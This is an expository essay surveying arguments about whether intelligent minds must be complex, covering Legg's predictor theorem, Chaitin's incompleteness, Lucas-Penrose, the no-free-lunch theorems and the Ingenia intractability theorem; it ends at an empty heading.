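The short predictor is also too slow to use. After seeing 50 bits, it has to run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 160,000 years to make one prediction.

The lower bound returns once running time counts. The program that generates the defeating sequence only runs the predictor and reverses its answer, so it takes about as long per bit as the predictor does. A predictor with no more time per bit than the programs it predicts must therefore be about n bits long to learn all such programs of up to n bits. Legg pointed out that the same reasoning works for memory, and for any other measure of complexity that reversing a bit barely increases.

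This version is more relevant to real minds, since a brain or computer is much smaller than the world it predicts and cannot outcompute it. But the defeating sequence is still contrived. Weather data, for example, do not depend on anyone's forecasting program. An opponent in a game could produce such a sequence, but only with a copy of the predictor.

Cryptography provides more natural examples. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key, say 256 bits long, into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. Including the key makes a predictor 256 bits longer but lets it get every bit right almost instantly. Without the key, it may have to try up to 2^256 keys, or about 10^77.

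In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) uses a similar example in a theoretical model of machine learning. He treats a network's weights as "advice", meaning stored information that lets a program run fast. Training takes months, but the network can answer a question in seconds or minutes because the weights save it from repeating the training. The training procedure is typically a single uniform algorithm, so in the terms used here, the written program can be simple even when the learned state is large.

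Fortnow also proved that if an efficient model learns from the output of a pseudorandom generator and fits the data at least as well as pure chance would, it must assign almost the same probabilities as pure chance. He argues that machine learning handles complexity this way, by assigning probabilities to whatever it cannot work out. This further weakens the case that powerful predictors must be long, because Legg required a predictor to be right every time from some point on, but a useful mind can often manage with good probabilities.

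### Whether efficient universal prediction is possible

A short program might also be able to predict all efficiently generated sequences in reasonable time. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) describes one that would do so if a certain assumption holds.

Their program observes the output of an unknown program that is s bits long, takes t steps and may use random numbers. The user supplies s and t. With at least s / (ε²δ) observations, ignoring a constant factor, the predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the rounds. For a 1,000-bit program, about a million observations times that constant are enough to get within 0.1 in 90% of rounds. For a fixed δ, the running time grows only as a power of t/ε.

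This does not contradict Legg's theorem, because the predictor has more time than the programs it predicts. But it needs only polynomially more time, far less than the exponential advantage in Legg's lemma.

The assumption is that a computer can efficiently estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. This would follow if NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check, were also easy to solve on average. Such an estimate would also break modern cryptography, because it would distinguish the output of a pseudorandom generator from a string of coin flips. The generator's output has a short, fast description (the generator and its key), which coin flips almost never have.

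Most computer scientists believe that secure cryptography exists. If they are right, no efficient program can predict every efficiently generated sequence. Any real predictor must then specialize, store information such as keys, or fail to distinguish some regular sequences from random ones. This does not show how much a mind must store to deal with ordinary surroundings, because they rarely require breaking a cipher.

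### Simple learners that become complicated

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, asks whether someone could write an elegant program for intelligence, and whether it would be safer than today's neural networks. He thinks a fairly short program is possible but would become complicated as it learned and modified itself, until its contents looked like noise. He calls the essay "intuitive speculation" and considers the question open.

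One of Wyeth's reasons is Legg's theorem. The procedure for training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is fairly simple, but the trained model that people use is not. It can pick up new patterns from the text it is given, as *Paradigms for Computation* (2025), another online essay, also observes. Wyeth suggests that the trained model is the predictor to which Legg's theorem applies.

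This is a reasonable way to apply the theorem, but a learner cannot escape the bound just by growing. Suppose a 10,000-bit program keeps learning from a single sequence. What it learns depends only on its own code and the bits it has read, so the whole process still counts as one 10,000-bit predictor, and it will never learn to predict some sequence that a program of about 10,000 bits can generate. A language model is different because it learns from one body of data and then predicts another. Its weights become part of the predictor, and they contain information from human text, much as Putnam's method depended on hypotheses from other people.

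Even so, the theorem does not explain why language models are so large. It requires information about extremely slow programs, and human text contains little of that. Limited time and data are more likely explanations.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested that a shorter predictor might lose little. It could store the first binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program eventually stops, and use them to decide how long to run other programs. Each extra digit would, on average, halve the total weight of the programs the predictor handles badly, so 20 digits would leave about a millionth of that weight. The predictor would still fail by the standard of Legg's theorem because it misses some sequences.

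Wyeth also cites Blum's theorem about problems with no fastest program, and another commenter sketched its proof. The proof uses a problem that involves simulating a list of programs, and a solver can save time by storing the results for the first few in a table. A longer table always makes the solver faster, so a program can always be sped up by making it longer, at least for problems designed to have this property.

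In a comment on Wyeth's essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether an AI's source code would contain facts like "tires are usually black." If it did, the code would be enormously complicated, because the world is. If it didn't, the code would have to be a learning algorithm that finds such facts, and the AI would have to store them elsewhere. That algorithm could be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky regards GPT-3 as inscrutable.

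The wider debate in 2025 was about whether AI systems were always bound to be inscrutable. Some participants thought Legg had proved that a system must be as complex as the sequence it predicts. The example of a million coin flips followed by 0s shows that this is a misreading. The theorem applies to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to a certain complexity, and to some individual sequences that are exceptionally slow to compute.

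Others argued that a large learned state can be readable. A learner could store a billion concepts in a known format, with a known procedure for using them. Like an encyclopedia, it would have a large description length but few distinct mechanisms. Byrnes's argument shows that the system must hold the facts somewhere, but doesn't establish how many kinds of mechanisms it needs to hold them.

### The argument from simple physics

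Another reply to Byrnes is that the world may be simple, in the sense of having a short description. The laws of physics might be short, and the universe might have started in a simple state. A short program could then generate its whole history, including tires and their colour.

The usual counter-reply takes Yudkowsky's remark about picking out the Earth and applies it to a single observer. To predict what that observer will see next, a program has to locate them within the universe.

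Picking out one atom among 10^80 by its position takes only about 266 bits, but specifying how chance events turned out takes many more. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of such an event happens in some branch of the universe, so a simple law can generate all the branches together. But an observer lives in one branch, and identifying that branch takes one more bit for each event with two equally likely outcomes. The colour of tires depends on a long history of such events.

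Some theorists want to judge a hypothesis only by the complexity of its physical laws, leaving out the information that locates the observer. Critics respond that nobody can build an agent that sees the universe from outside. Every agent has limited sensors in a particular place, and has to work out where it is from what those sensors detect.

But the information about location does not have to be in the written program, because an agent can acquire it by observation. Similarly, the predictor that always guesses 0 needs no advance knowledge of the million coin flips. Future chance events don't increase what the agent must store, since no amount of stored information would predict them. The counter-reply therefore supports the claim that the learned state must be complex, but it is compatible with a short written program.

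Limits on running time lead to the same conclusion. Even if someone knew the exact laws and the right branch, they would have to simulate billions of years of history to work out the colour of tires from them. An agent that has to answer quickly is much better off remembering that tires are usually black.

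## Arguments from the limits of formal deduction to the nature of minds

Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems regardless of how many axioms they have, so it doesn't by itself support the claim that minds must be complex. In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician at IBM, proposed a connection between the theorem and complexity. He proved a version of the theorem about description length, and Legg later modelled his own result about unprovable predictors on Chaitin's. Other writers went further and argued that no program, simple or complex, could match a human mind.

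### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin's theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. For each such system there is a number c such that the system cannot prove, for any string x and any n above c, that x has a description length above n bits. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) adds that one can calculate a suitable c from the system.

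The proof uses a program like Legg's, except that it searches for complex strings instead of powerful predictors. It goes through the system's proofs in order until it finds one showing that a particular string has a description length above n, then prints that string.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) suggests 5,000 bits as a possible description length for ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can derive almost all of their subject. Suppose the code that searches ZFC's proofs takes another 480 bits. The threshold n = 5,500 takes 13 bits to write down, so the whole program is 5,493 bits long. If it ever printed a string, ZFC would have proved that the string has no description of 5,500 bits or fewer, yet the program itself would be such a description. So unless ZFC proves something false, the search never ends.

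Almost every string of 6,000 coin flips has a description length above 5,500 bits, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in 10^150 is an exception. Yet ZFC cannot prove that any particular string has a description length this high. The limit on provable description length depends on the formal system and the programming language, and *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates it at no more than 100,000 bits for most natural choices.

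It is often easy to prove that a string is simple by giving a short program that prints it. A proof that a string is complex has to rule out every shorter program, and some of those programs run forever but the formal system cannot prove that they do.

### Ten pounds of axioms

In *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, Chaitin (1982) wanted to measure the power of axioms as if by weight, and to show that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, he put the idea as "you can only get out as much as you put in". His example was the halting probability, whose binary digits have no pattern. He said that essentially the only way to prove the value of a particular digit is to assume it as an axiom.

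If this lesson held for reasoning in general, it would support the case for complex minds. A mind with a short program would start with axioms that contain little information, and no amount of thinking would let it reach truths that contain more.

Chaitin did not use it that way. He thought mathematicians should be more willing to adopt new axioms when the evidence favours them, as physicists do. He also credited the computer scientists John McCarthy and Jacob Schwartz with making him realize that Gödel's theorem is no obstacle to a practical AI based on formal logic.

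### Why heavier axioms need not prove more

Van Lambalgen (1989), in *Algorithmic information theory*, questioned whether Chaitin's theorem supports the lesson Chaitin drew from it. He argued in part that between ordinary arithmetic and set theory there are infinitely many systems, each stronger than the last, that all have the same limit c. The limit therefore doesn't track how much a system can prove.

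Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, went further and called the usual interpretation false. One of his examples compares two sets of axioms. The first is a huge list of equations of the form n = n, with numbers so irregular that the list has an enormous description length. The second is the single axiom that everything equals itself. This short axiom proves every equation on the list and infinitely many others, so the system with the longer description proves less. Since n can be a random number with a million digits, a tiny axiom can also yield theorems of any description length.

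Similarly, adding thousands of complicated abbreviations to a simple system of arithmetic makes its axioms far longer, but the system proves nothing new in its original vocabulary and its limit stays the same.

Raatikainen listed all programs in a fixed order and measured a string's complexity by the position of the first program that prints it. He traced the limit instead to the first program on the list that runs forever without the system being able to prove that it does. The system can never rule out that this program will eventually print a given string, so it cannot prove that any string has a complexity greater than the program's position. That position is a poor measure of the system's strength. Adding a finite list of facts about which programs never stop can give a very weak arithmetic a higher limit than second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics,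 even though the weak system would still prove hardly any mathematics.

He also showed that reordering the programs can make the limit zero for every sound theory from the weakest arithmetic up to ZFC. A defender of Chaitin could dismiss such an order as contrived. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) notes that Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" choices of language to give almost the same complexity for the text of *War and Peace*. But the example of the irregular equations does not depend on an odd choice of language.

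A weaker version of Chaitin's principle holds. *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* proves that a theory's theorems cannot be much more complex than the theory if one measures a theorem's complexity as its description length minus its own length. By this measure, a long random equation no longer counts as complex. This version limits the complexity of the theorems a given system can prove, but it doesn't imply that a system with more complex axioms proves more.

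The logician Torkel Franzén also criticized Chaitin's work in his 2005 guide to the use and abuse of Gödel's theorem. According to Zach's review of the book, Franzén answered another popular inference, that Gödel's theorems rule out a complete theory of physics, by pointing out that the theory's arithmetic would be incomplete but its description of the physical world might still be complete. Zach thought Franzén was sometimes too quick to dismiss respectable philosophical arguments. The same distinction is useful for minds, because someone who can't prove certain truths of arithmetic may still be able to drive a car or run a business.

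### The argument that a closed system cannot improve itself

Description length also appears in an argument against self-improving AI, which Yudkowsky set out in order to rebut it in *Complexity and Intelligence*:

1. A closed system without true randomness cannot increase its description length.
2. A program that can tell, for every program of up to N bits, whether it will ever stop must have a description length of about N bits or more.
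3. So a system must increase its description length to solve a wider range of problems.
4. So a closed system cannot make itself more intelligent.

The second premise is true, by a diagonal argument like Legg's. Given a solver, one can write a slightly longer program that runs the solver on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the solver's answer, so the solver never gives a correct answer about that program.

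Yudkowsky replied that the third step is a non sequitur. The second premise implies that a solver with a wide range must have a large description length, but a solver can have a large description length without having a wide range. "Swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too," he wrote, but it will not make anyone better at mathematics.

There is still a limit to what a closed system can ever solve, but real systems are probably far below it. Yudkowsky gave an example using Turing machines, simple abstract computers whose size one can measure by their number of internal states. He said he would be astonished if any machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. A system far below its limit has plenty of room to improve without new information. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, went from random moves to superhuman play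 without its description length ever exceeding that of its training program and random seed.

Yudkowsky argued that a mind could get better at mathematics without looking at the world, because a closed system with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have within some number of steps, along with its own reactions. If reading a brilliant proof would teach it something, it could learn the same thing from the imagined version. The exception would be something like a light in the sky that flashed correct answers to the halting problem. But a system that could not check the answers would benefit only if it had been built to trust the light and was lucky that the light was right.

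This reply relies on unlimited memory, and the list of possible experiences is astronomically long. A real system that reads a proof in a book avoids a search it could never finish, and it cannot work out contingent facts, such as the layout of a city, without observation. For these reasons, and not because of the theorem about description length, observation matters a great deal in practice.

Yudkowsky also imagined a 400-bit program that generates a universe in which life evolves and builds a vast civilization. The entire civilization's description length would be 400 bits, far less than that of one human brain. It would presumably be much better at mathematics than any human, though some 400-bit programs would still defeat it. Nobody has such a program, but the example shows why a small description length doesn't by itself imply a weak reasoner.

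### Random bits as axioms

The bucket of random bits has a formal counterpart. Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, considered a mathematician who tosses a coin n times and adds an axiom saying that the resulting string has a description length of at least n − 1,000. The probability that the axiom is false is below 2^−1000, which is small enough to ignore. By Chaitin's theorem, ordinary arithmetic cannot prove the axiom when n is large. With a million tosses, the mathematician almost certainly adds a new truth, and nearly a million bits of description length, to the axioms.

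Yet such axioms do not help the mathematician answer a question chosen beforehand. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that if this method can prove a given statement with a probability greater than the small risk of error, arithmetic can already prove it without the random axioms.

Random axioms may still shorten proofs, although they don't provide new answers. The team showed that if one could always convert a proof with random axioms into an ordinary proof of similar length, then NP and PSPACE, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, would be the same.

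Chaitin pointed out that a single well-chosen N-bit number, a count like the one stored in Legg's predictor, is enough to determine which programs shorter than N bits ever stop. He called this number "the ideal, perfect mathematical axiom" but useless, because deducing anything from it takes so long. He concluded that the number of bits in the axioms trades off against the length of the proofs.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

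In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. The mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). For any suitable formal system F, Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, then G would be false. So if F proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

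Lucas and Penrose add that a human who follows this reasoning can see that G is true, which F cannot do. Any program that proves theorems corresponds to some such system, and the same reasoning applies to every one, so they conclude that no program can equal a human mathematician. Penrose infers that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate, and suggests looking for it in a future theory of quantum gravity.

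Lucas and Penrose's conclusion is stronger than the claim that minds are complex, and it doesn't support that claim. If they were right, adding more mechanisms to a program would never be enough to match a human mind, because the longer program would have its own Gödel sentence. Something uncomputable can also be simple to state. Solomonoff's formula, for example, is uncomputable but fits on one line.

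Most logicians reject the argument. The mathematician in the story knows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can usually prove this too. To know that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for a short list of textbook axioms, but hardly for a program that imitates everything a human mathematician does. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one, and so be unable to write down their own G.

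People are also not reliably consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years developing a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it led to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem sets no limit on the intelligence of a reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes and corrects them, a point Alan Turing made about machines in 1947.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes another difficulty from the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who asked what sort of machine, outputs and human are being compared. A real mathematician proves finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. To get a contradiction with Gödel's theorem, Lucas and Penrose need an idealized human who never makes a mistake or runs out of time. It's not clear that facts about this idealized human tell us anything about brains.

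### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also conclude that machines cannot match human intelligence, but they start from the complexity of the brain. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) argues, in outline:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
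3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can construct such a model of a complex system.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in yet another sense. They call a system complex if we cannot predict its behaviour mathematically well enough for technology to rely on the predictions. Averaging over space and time loses information about such a system, and what it does next depends on more than its last step or two. They regard turbulence as among the simplest complex systems. A system can be complex in this sense and still follow short rules, so premise 1, even if true, doesn't establish how long the brain's description is or how many mechanisms the brain has.

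Rapaport objected that premise 4 confuses what is mathematically impossible with what current methods cannot do. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean a mathematical impossibility, like that of solving the halting problem. But the halting problem has been proved unsolvable, and they offer no proof of their own claim. Their evidence is that current methods fail, and at one point they say it is impossible to model the central nervous system "using any existing form of mathematics". They reply that new methods would require a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite physicists who thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport answered that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also noted that a complex systems textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes such systems as algorithmic.

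Premise 2 is weaker still. Rapaport distinguished emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, from simulating it, which only requires the same results. An AI would only need to come within the range of human abilities, and a simulation might be enough for that. Engineers build aircraft even though they cannot predict every eddy in the air around a wing. Natural selection produced brains without a model of a brain, and the designers of a machine that learns don't have to specify the finished mind.

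Landgrebe and Smith also require a machine to predict its surroundings more reliably than people do. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability that mathematical proof provides, whereas Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He argued that every thinker works with a partial model of the world, and may have to, because a mind that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

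Language was a test case for both sides. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably already responded that way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. His reply as a whole shows that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved human-level AI impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can build it.

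### Why correct theorems misled people

Computers have become good at mathematics, although many able people concluded from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that computers would never do it creatively. The theorems are correct. No program can list a set of axioms that is consistent and settles every question of arithmetic, so it seemed that humans would always have to choose the axioms.

One explanation is that people pictured a computer as cut off from the world, printing whatever follows from a fixed set of instructions. Human mathematicians, by contrast, see things in the world, get interested in some of them, and choose axioms to describe them. But a computer can also take in a great deal from outside. A language model's training text, for example, is vastly larger than its written program.

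The founders of computer science did consider input. Turing's universal machine of 1936 reads the description of another machine and imitates it. They said less about learning and about programs that are allowed to be wrong. A learning program usually succeeds, but misleading input can make it fail, so it lacks the certainty of logic.

A program that is allowed to revise its answer can eventually settle on the right one when asked whether any other program will ever stop. It first answers "no", runs the other program, and changes its answer to "yes" if that program stops. This takes a few lines of code and at most one change of answer. It does not violate Turing's theorem, because while the answer is "no", nobody can tell from watching whether it is final. Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold studied this kind of trial-and-error computation in the 1960s, but most of the debate about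 minds and machines continued to assume programs that never revise their answers.

The theorems also describe what a machine can do with unlimited time and other resources, whereas most of the difficulty in explaining human intelligence is that people can do so much with very limited resources.

### What the theorems establish about any reasoner

Three limits apply to humans and machines alike, provided they meet the conditions:

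- **Gödel and Rosser:** If a program could list all the statements a reasoner accepts, and these include basic arithmetic and everything that follows from it without a contradiction, then the reasoner leaves some arithmetical statement undecided.
- **Chaitin:** Under the same conditions, there is a limit beyond which the reasoner never accepts that any particular string has a greater description length.
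- **Turing:** If a computable reasoner always gives a final answer about whether a program will stop, then it is wrong about some program only slightly longer than its own description.

Nobody knows whether people satisfy the conditions for the first two limits. People contradict themselves, and they withdraw statements they once accepted. If the brain is computable, the third limit applies to a person with unlimited time and paper as much as to a computer.

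None of the three depends on whether a reasoner is simple or complicated. Every program has a limit, though a longer program's limit may be higher. The theorems do imply a minimum description length for one ability, telling whether programs up to a given length will ever stop. Humans have very little of this ability. Mathematicians worked for decades to determine which five-state Turing machines eventually stop, and settled the last cases only in 2024.

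## Whether the cost of search forces minds to be complicated

The theorems of Gödel, Chaitin and Turing apply to a reasoner however much time it has, but the most practical argument for complicated minds is about reasoners that have to answer soon. Blind proof search needs only a short program, but it takes too long for all but the shortest proofs. A fast enough reasoner must know which deductions to skip, and according to this argument, that requires a great deal of special knowledge.

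### What guidance does to a search

Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with 10 choices at each step. That makes 10^20 possible paths. A heuristic can shorten the search by rejecting some of the choices at each step. The times below are for a computer that tries a billion paths a second.

| Choices left at each step | Paths of 20 steps | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^20 | about 3,200 years |
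| 5 | about 10^14 | about 26 hours |
| 3 | about 3.5 billion | 3.5 seconds |
| 2 | about a million | a thousandth of a second |

In a 20-step proof with ten choices at each step, a heuristic that rejects eight of the ten makes the search nearly a hundred trillion times shorter, and it doesn't need to encode the proof to do so.

With two choices left at each step, the number of paths still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A 60-step proof has about 10^18 paths, which would take the same computer more than 36 years to search. The heuristic also has to be reliable. If there is only one proof, 20 steps long, and the heuristic keeps the right choice at each step 95% of the time, it will keep all 20 right choices only about 36% of the time.

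### Whether the guidance has to be complicated

Narrowing ten choices to two takes about 2.3 bits of information, so hints that do this at each step of a 20-step proof come to about 46 bits. For a million such theorems, a reasoner would have to store 46 million bits if the hints were all unrelated, but only one rule if that rule gave all the right hints. The argument that search requires complicated minds therefore depends on how far the hints can be compressed, which varies a lot between subjects.

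Sometimes a short rule makes the search unnecessary. To find the largest number that divides two 100-digit numbers, a naive program might try up to 10^100 candidates. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. It needs at most 500 divisions, and a programmer can write it in three lines.

Doctors can't use a formula to work out which diseases cause a rash, so guidance for diagnosis has to include thousands of separate facts. But one procedure for looking up and weighing the facts could use them all, as with an encyclopedia.

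A program can also build up a large amount of guidance as it runs, so the guidance doesn't have to be written into its code. Suppose a program that searches for proofs keeps a count for each kind of step in each kind of situation. Whenever it finds a proof, it adds one to the counts for the steps in that proof, and in later searches it tries the steps with the highest counts first. This rule takes a few lines of code, but the table of counts could grow to millions of entries.

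A learner like this needs some successes to learn from, and blind search will never find a 20-step proof. But a search for a five-step proof has only 100,000 paths to try, so the program could start with short proofs and use what it learned to find progressively longer ones. AlphaGo Zero acquired its guidance in a broadly similar way, from its own games. The method works only if long proofs resemble short ones closely enough for the counts to remain useful, which depends on the subject, not the learning rule.

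So the amount of computation that search takes is a good reason to expect a fast reasoner to contain a lot of knowledge, at least in subjects like medicine. To conclude that the reasoner also needs a complicated written program, one would have to show that no simple rule could learn that knowledge in a reasonable time.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some people think mathematicians have shown that the cost of search forces minds to be complicated. In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved, in several "no free lunch" theorems, that no learning algorithm is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

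Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version for classification, the task of putting items into categories. An algorithm sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the labels of the rest. If every possible labelling is equally likely and there are |Y| labels, then the expected proportion of wrong guesses is

(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

for every algorithm. With two labels, every algorithm is wrong half the time, as it would be if it tossed a coin.

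Three mushrooms, each edible or poisonous, can be labelled in eight ways. If you learn that the first two are edible, two labellings remain, and the third mushroom is edible in one and poisonous in the other. Since both are equally likely, knowing about the first two doesn't help you predict the third. Likewise, knowing that 999 mushrooms are edible wouldn't help you predict the thousandth.

These theorems give no reason to prefer many mechanisms to one, though people often cite them to argue that there is no general-purpose learning algorithm and that designers must build a separate one for each domain. On that argument, a general intelligence would have to be a collection of specialists. But such a collection, together with whatever chooses among the specialists, is also an algorithm, so the theorems apply to it too, and its average performance is no better than chance.

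Lattimore and Hutter themselves reply that the theorem depends on treating all problems as equally likely. Almost all labellings of a large set of items have no pattern, so this assumption amounts to expecting the world to behave like coin flips. Under that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would be no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow.

They propose using Solomonoff's weights instead, which favour labellings with short descriptions without favouring any particular kind of pattern. With two labels, they prove that some algorithm then has an average error below one half if there are enough items and only a fixed number of them are unlabelled. The proof uses the labelling that gives every item a 1, whose program is so short that its share of the total weight never falls below a fixed minimum, however many items there are. An algorithm that guesses 1 after seeing only 1s therefore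 does slightly better than chance on average.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" and note that under some other unequal weightings, every algorithm still does no better than chance. They also describe an algorithm that does well on all structured problems if it gets good training data, but a computer can only approach its answers in the limit.

The no-free-lunch theorems establish that a learner needs some bias, meaning a tendency to expect certain patterns more than others, but they set no minimum length for it. For example, "prefer short explanations" is a bias stated in three words. A critic could answer that applying this bias takes far too much computation, because it involves searching through programs, and that practical learners need more specific biases. That may be right, but it repeats the earlier argument about how much computation search takes, and the theorems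 don't strengthen that argument.

### The iron law of intelligence

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, John Tooby (2015) drew on evolutionary psychology, a field he helped to found, to make a related claim. His iron law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others." He concluded that no master algorithm for general intelligence can exist, and that minds become more intelligent by adding different programs. He called these programs "idiot savants", each gifted in one domain, such as spatial relations, contagion or other people's emotional expressions.

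Tooby's reason was that the universe is vast and brains are tiny. Evolution could only produce tricks that fit into a brain by leaving out nearly all the information about the world, and a trick that works in one domain leaves out information that another domain needs.

He also said that such a collection needs machinery to work out when each program does more good than harm, a common format for programs that store information in different forms, and rules about which program takes priority. Tooby learned about the need for priority rules halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety.

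The trade-off is real when programs compete for limited space, but it doesn't hold for every useful program. Learning Euclid's method does not make anyone worse at recognizing faces. A trick can also be bad at some problems without doing harm, if those problems never come up. Tooby's argument is mainly about what a mature mind contains, not what it has to start with.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a LessWrong essay, considers the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting on their own, because nobody needs a mind that does well in every possible environment. It raises the more useful question of whether a generalist might do much worse than a specialist that took the same effort to build.

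The essay illustrates this with invented scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and measures a mind's power by multiplying the three. Suppose minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialized mind gives the most power for the same effort. If combining two specialists ruins most of their abilities, networking them won't help either.

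Human beings are evidence against these numbers. As one commenter pointed out, people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any creature specialized for them. Another commenter suggested that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be one that acquires skills and produces specialized modules as needed. Such a mind would fit much of Tooby's description, but its designer would only have to write the part that acquires skills.

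### A conjecture that minds are intractable to design

Some writers extend this reasoning from the searches a mind carries out to the search for a mind itself, and argue that the problem is too hard for designers or evolution to solve.

Arguments about whether search forces minds to be complicated rely on complexity theory, which studies how running time grows with the size of a problem. A problem is tractable if some program solves it in a time that grows only as a power of its size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of tractable problems, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the two classes were the same, an algorithm could automate the proofs of mathematical theorems (Quanta Magazine, 2023), but most experts think they are different. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve every problem in NP.

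*Computation complexity of AGI design*, another LessWrong essay, conjectures that finding a highly intelligent program takes time exponential in the program's length. One reason it gives is that a general intelligence resembles a "magic wand" that solves every problem, since people could delegate every problem to it, and theorems in this area tend to rule out such wands. Another is that the obvious way to make Solomonoff induction computable is to limit each program to T steps, which multiplies the computation required by about 2^T.

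The essay measures the difficulty of producing a piece of code x by its Levin-Kolmogorov complexity, which combines program length with running time:

min { ℓ(p) + log T(p) : p produces x },

where ℓ(p) is the length of p and T(p) is the number of steps it takes. The conjecture is that this number is large for any general intelligence.

Evolution is an obvious difficulty for the essay's argument, because it had limited resources and still produced human beings. The essay answers that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. In an infinite universe, even a very improbable event happens somewhere, and observers exist only in the places where it happened. On this account, human intelligence combines an "easy" module, which natural selection could improve gradually, with a "hard" module that appeared by chance and contains most of the complexity. The author later called the essay's treatment of this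 kind of reasoning "unforgivably oversimplified".

One commenter also objected that the logarithm makes running time almost irrelevant. Making a program run a billion times longer adds only 30 bits, so the measure is mostly program length, and the essay gives no independent reason to think the program is long. Another commenter observed that exponential growth may not matter at the size of a human mind, and the author agreed that human-level AI might still be feasible with the resources available. The magic-wand analogy is also weak, because people are general intelligences and cannot solve every NP problem, as the author acknowledges.

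### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation but claim to prove that creating a system with human-like cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI built in the near future will be at best a "decoy".

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

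Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like and n is 100, a margin of 1/n² requires a success rate of 1.01%, compared with 1% for guessing.

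Dr. Ingenia has other advantages. Her data contain no errors, she can use any method that anyone will ever invent, a suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and she has to succeed only some of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be harder.

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of samples, each consisting of a string of bits and a label of 0 or 1, together with a promise that one of two things is true:

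- Some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- No program of at most k bits does noticeably better than a coin.

The problem is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions about NP. Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the samples to the learning method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
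2. Test the program that it produces on new samples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

A fast learning method would provide a fast solution to an intractable problem, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues named this result the Ingenia Theorem. They infer that AI systems must make errors in exponentially many situations, and that systems seem human-like because the tests are not rigorous enough.

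### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

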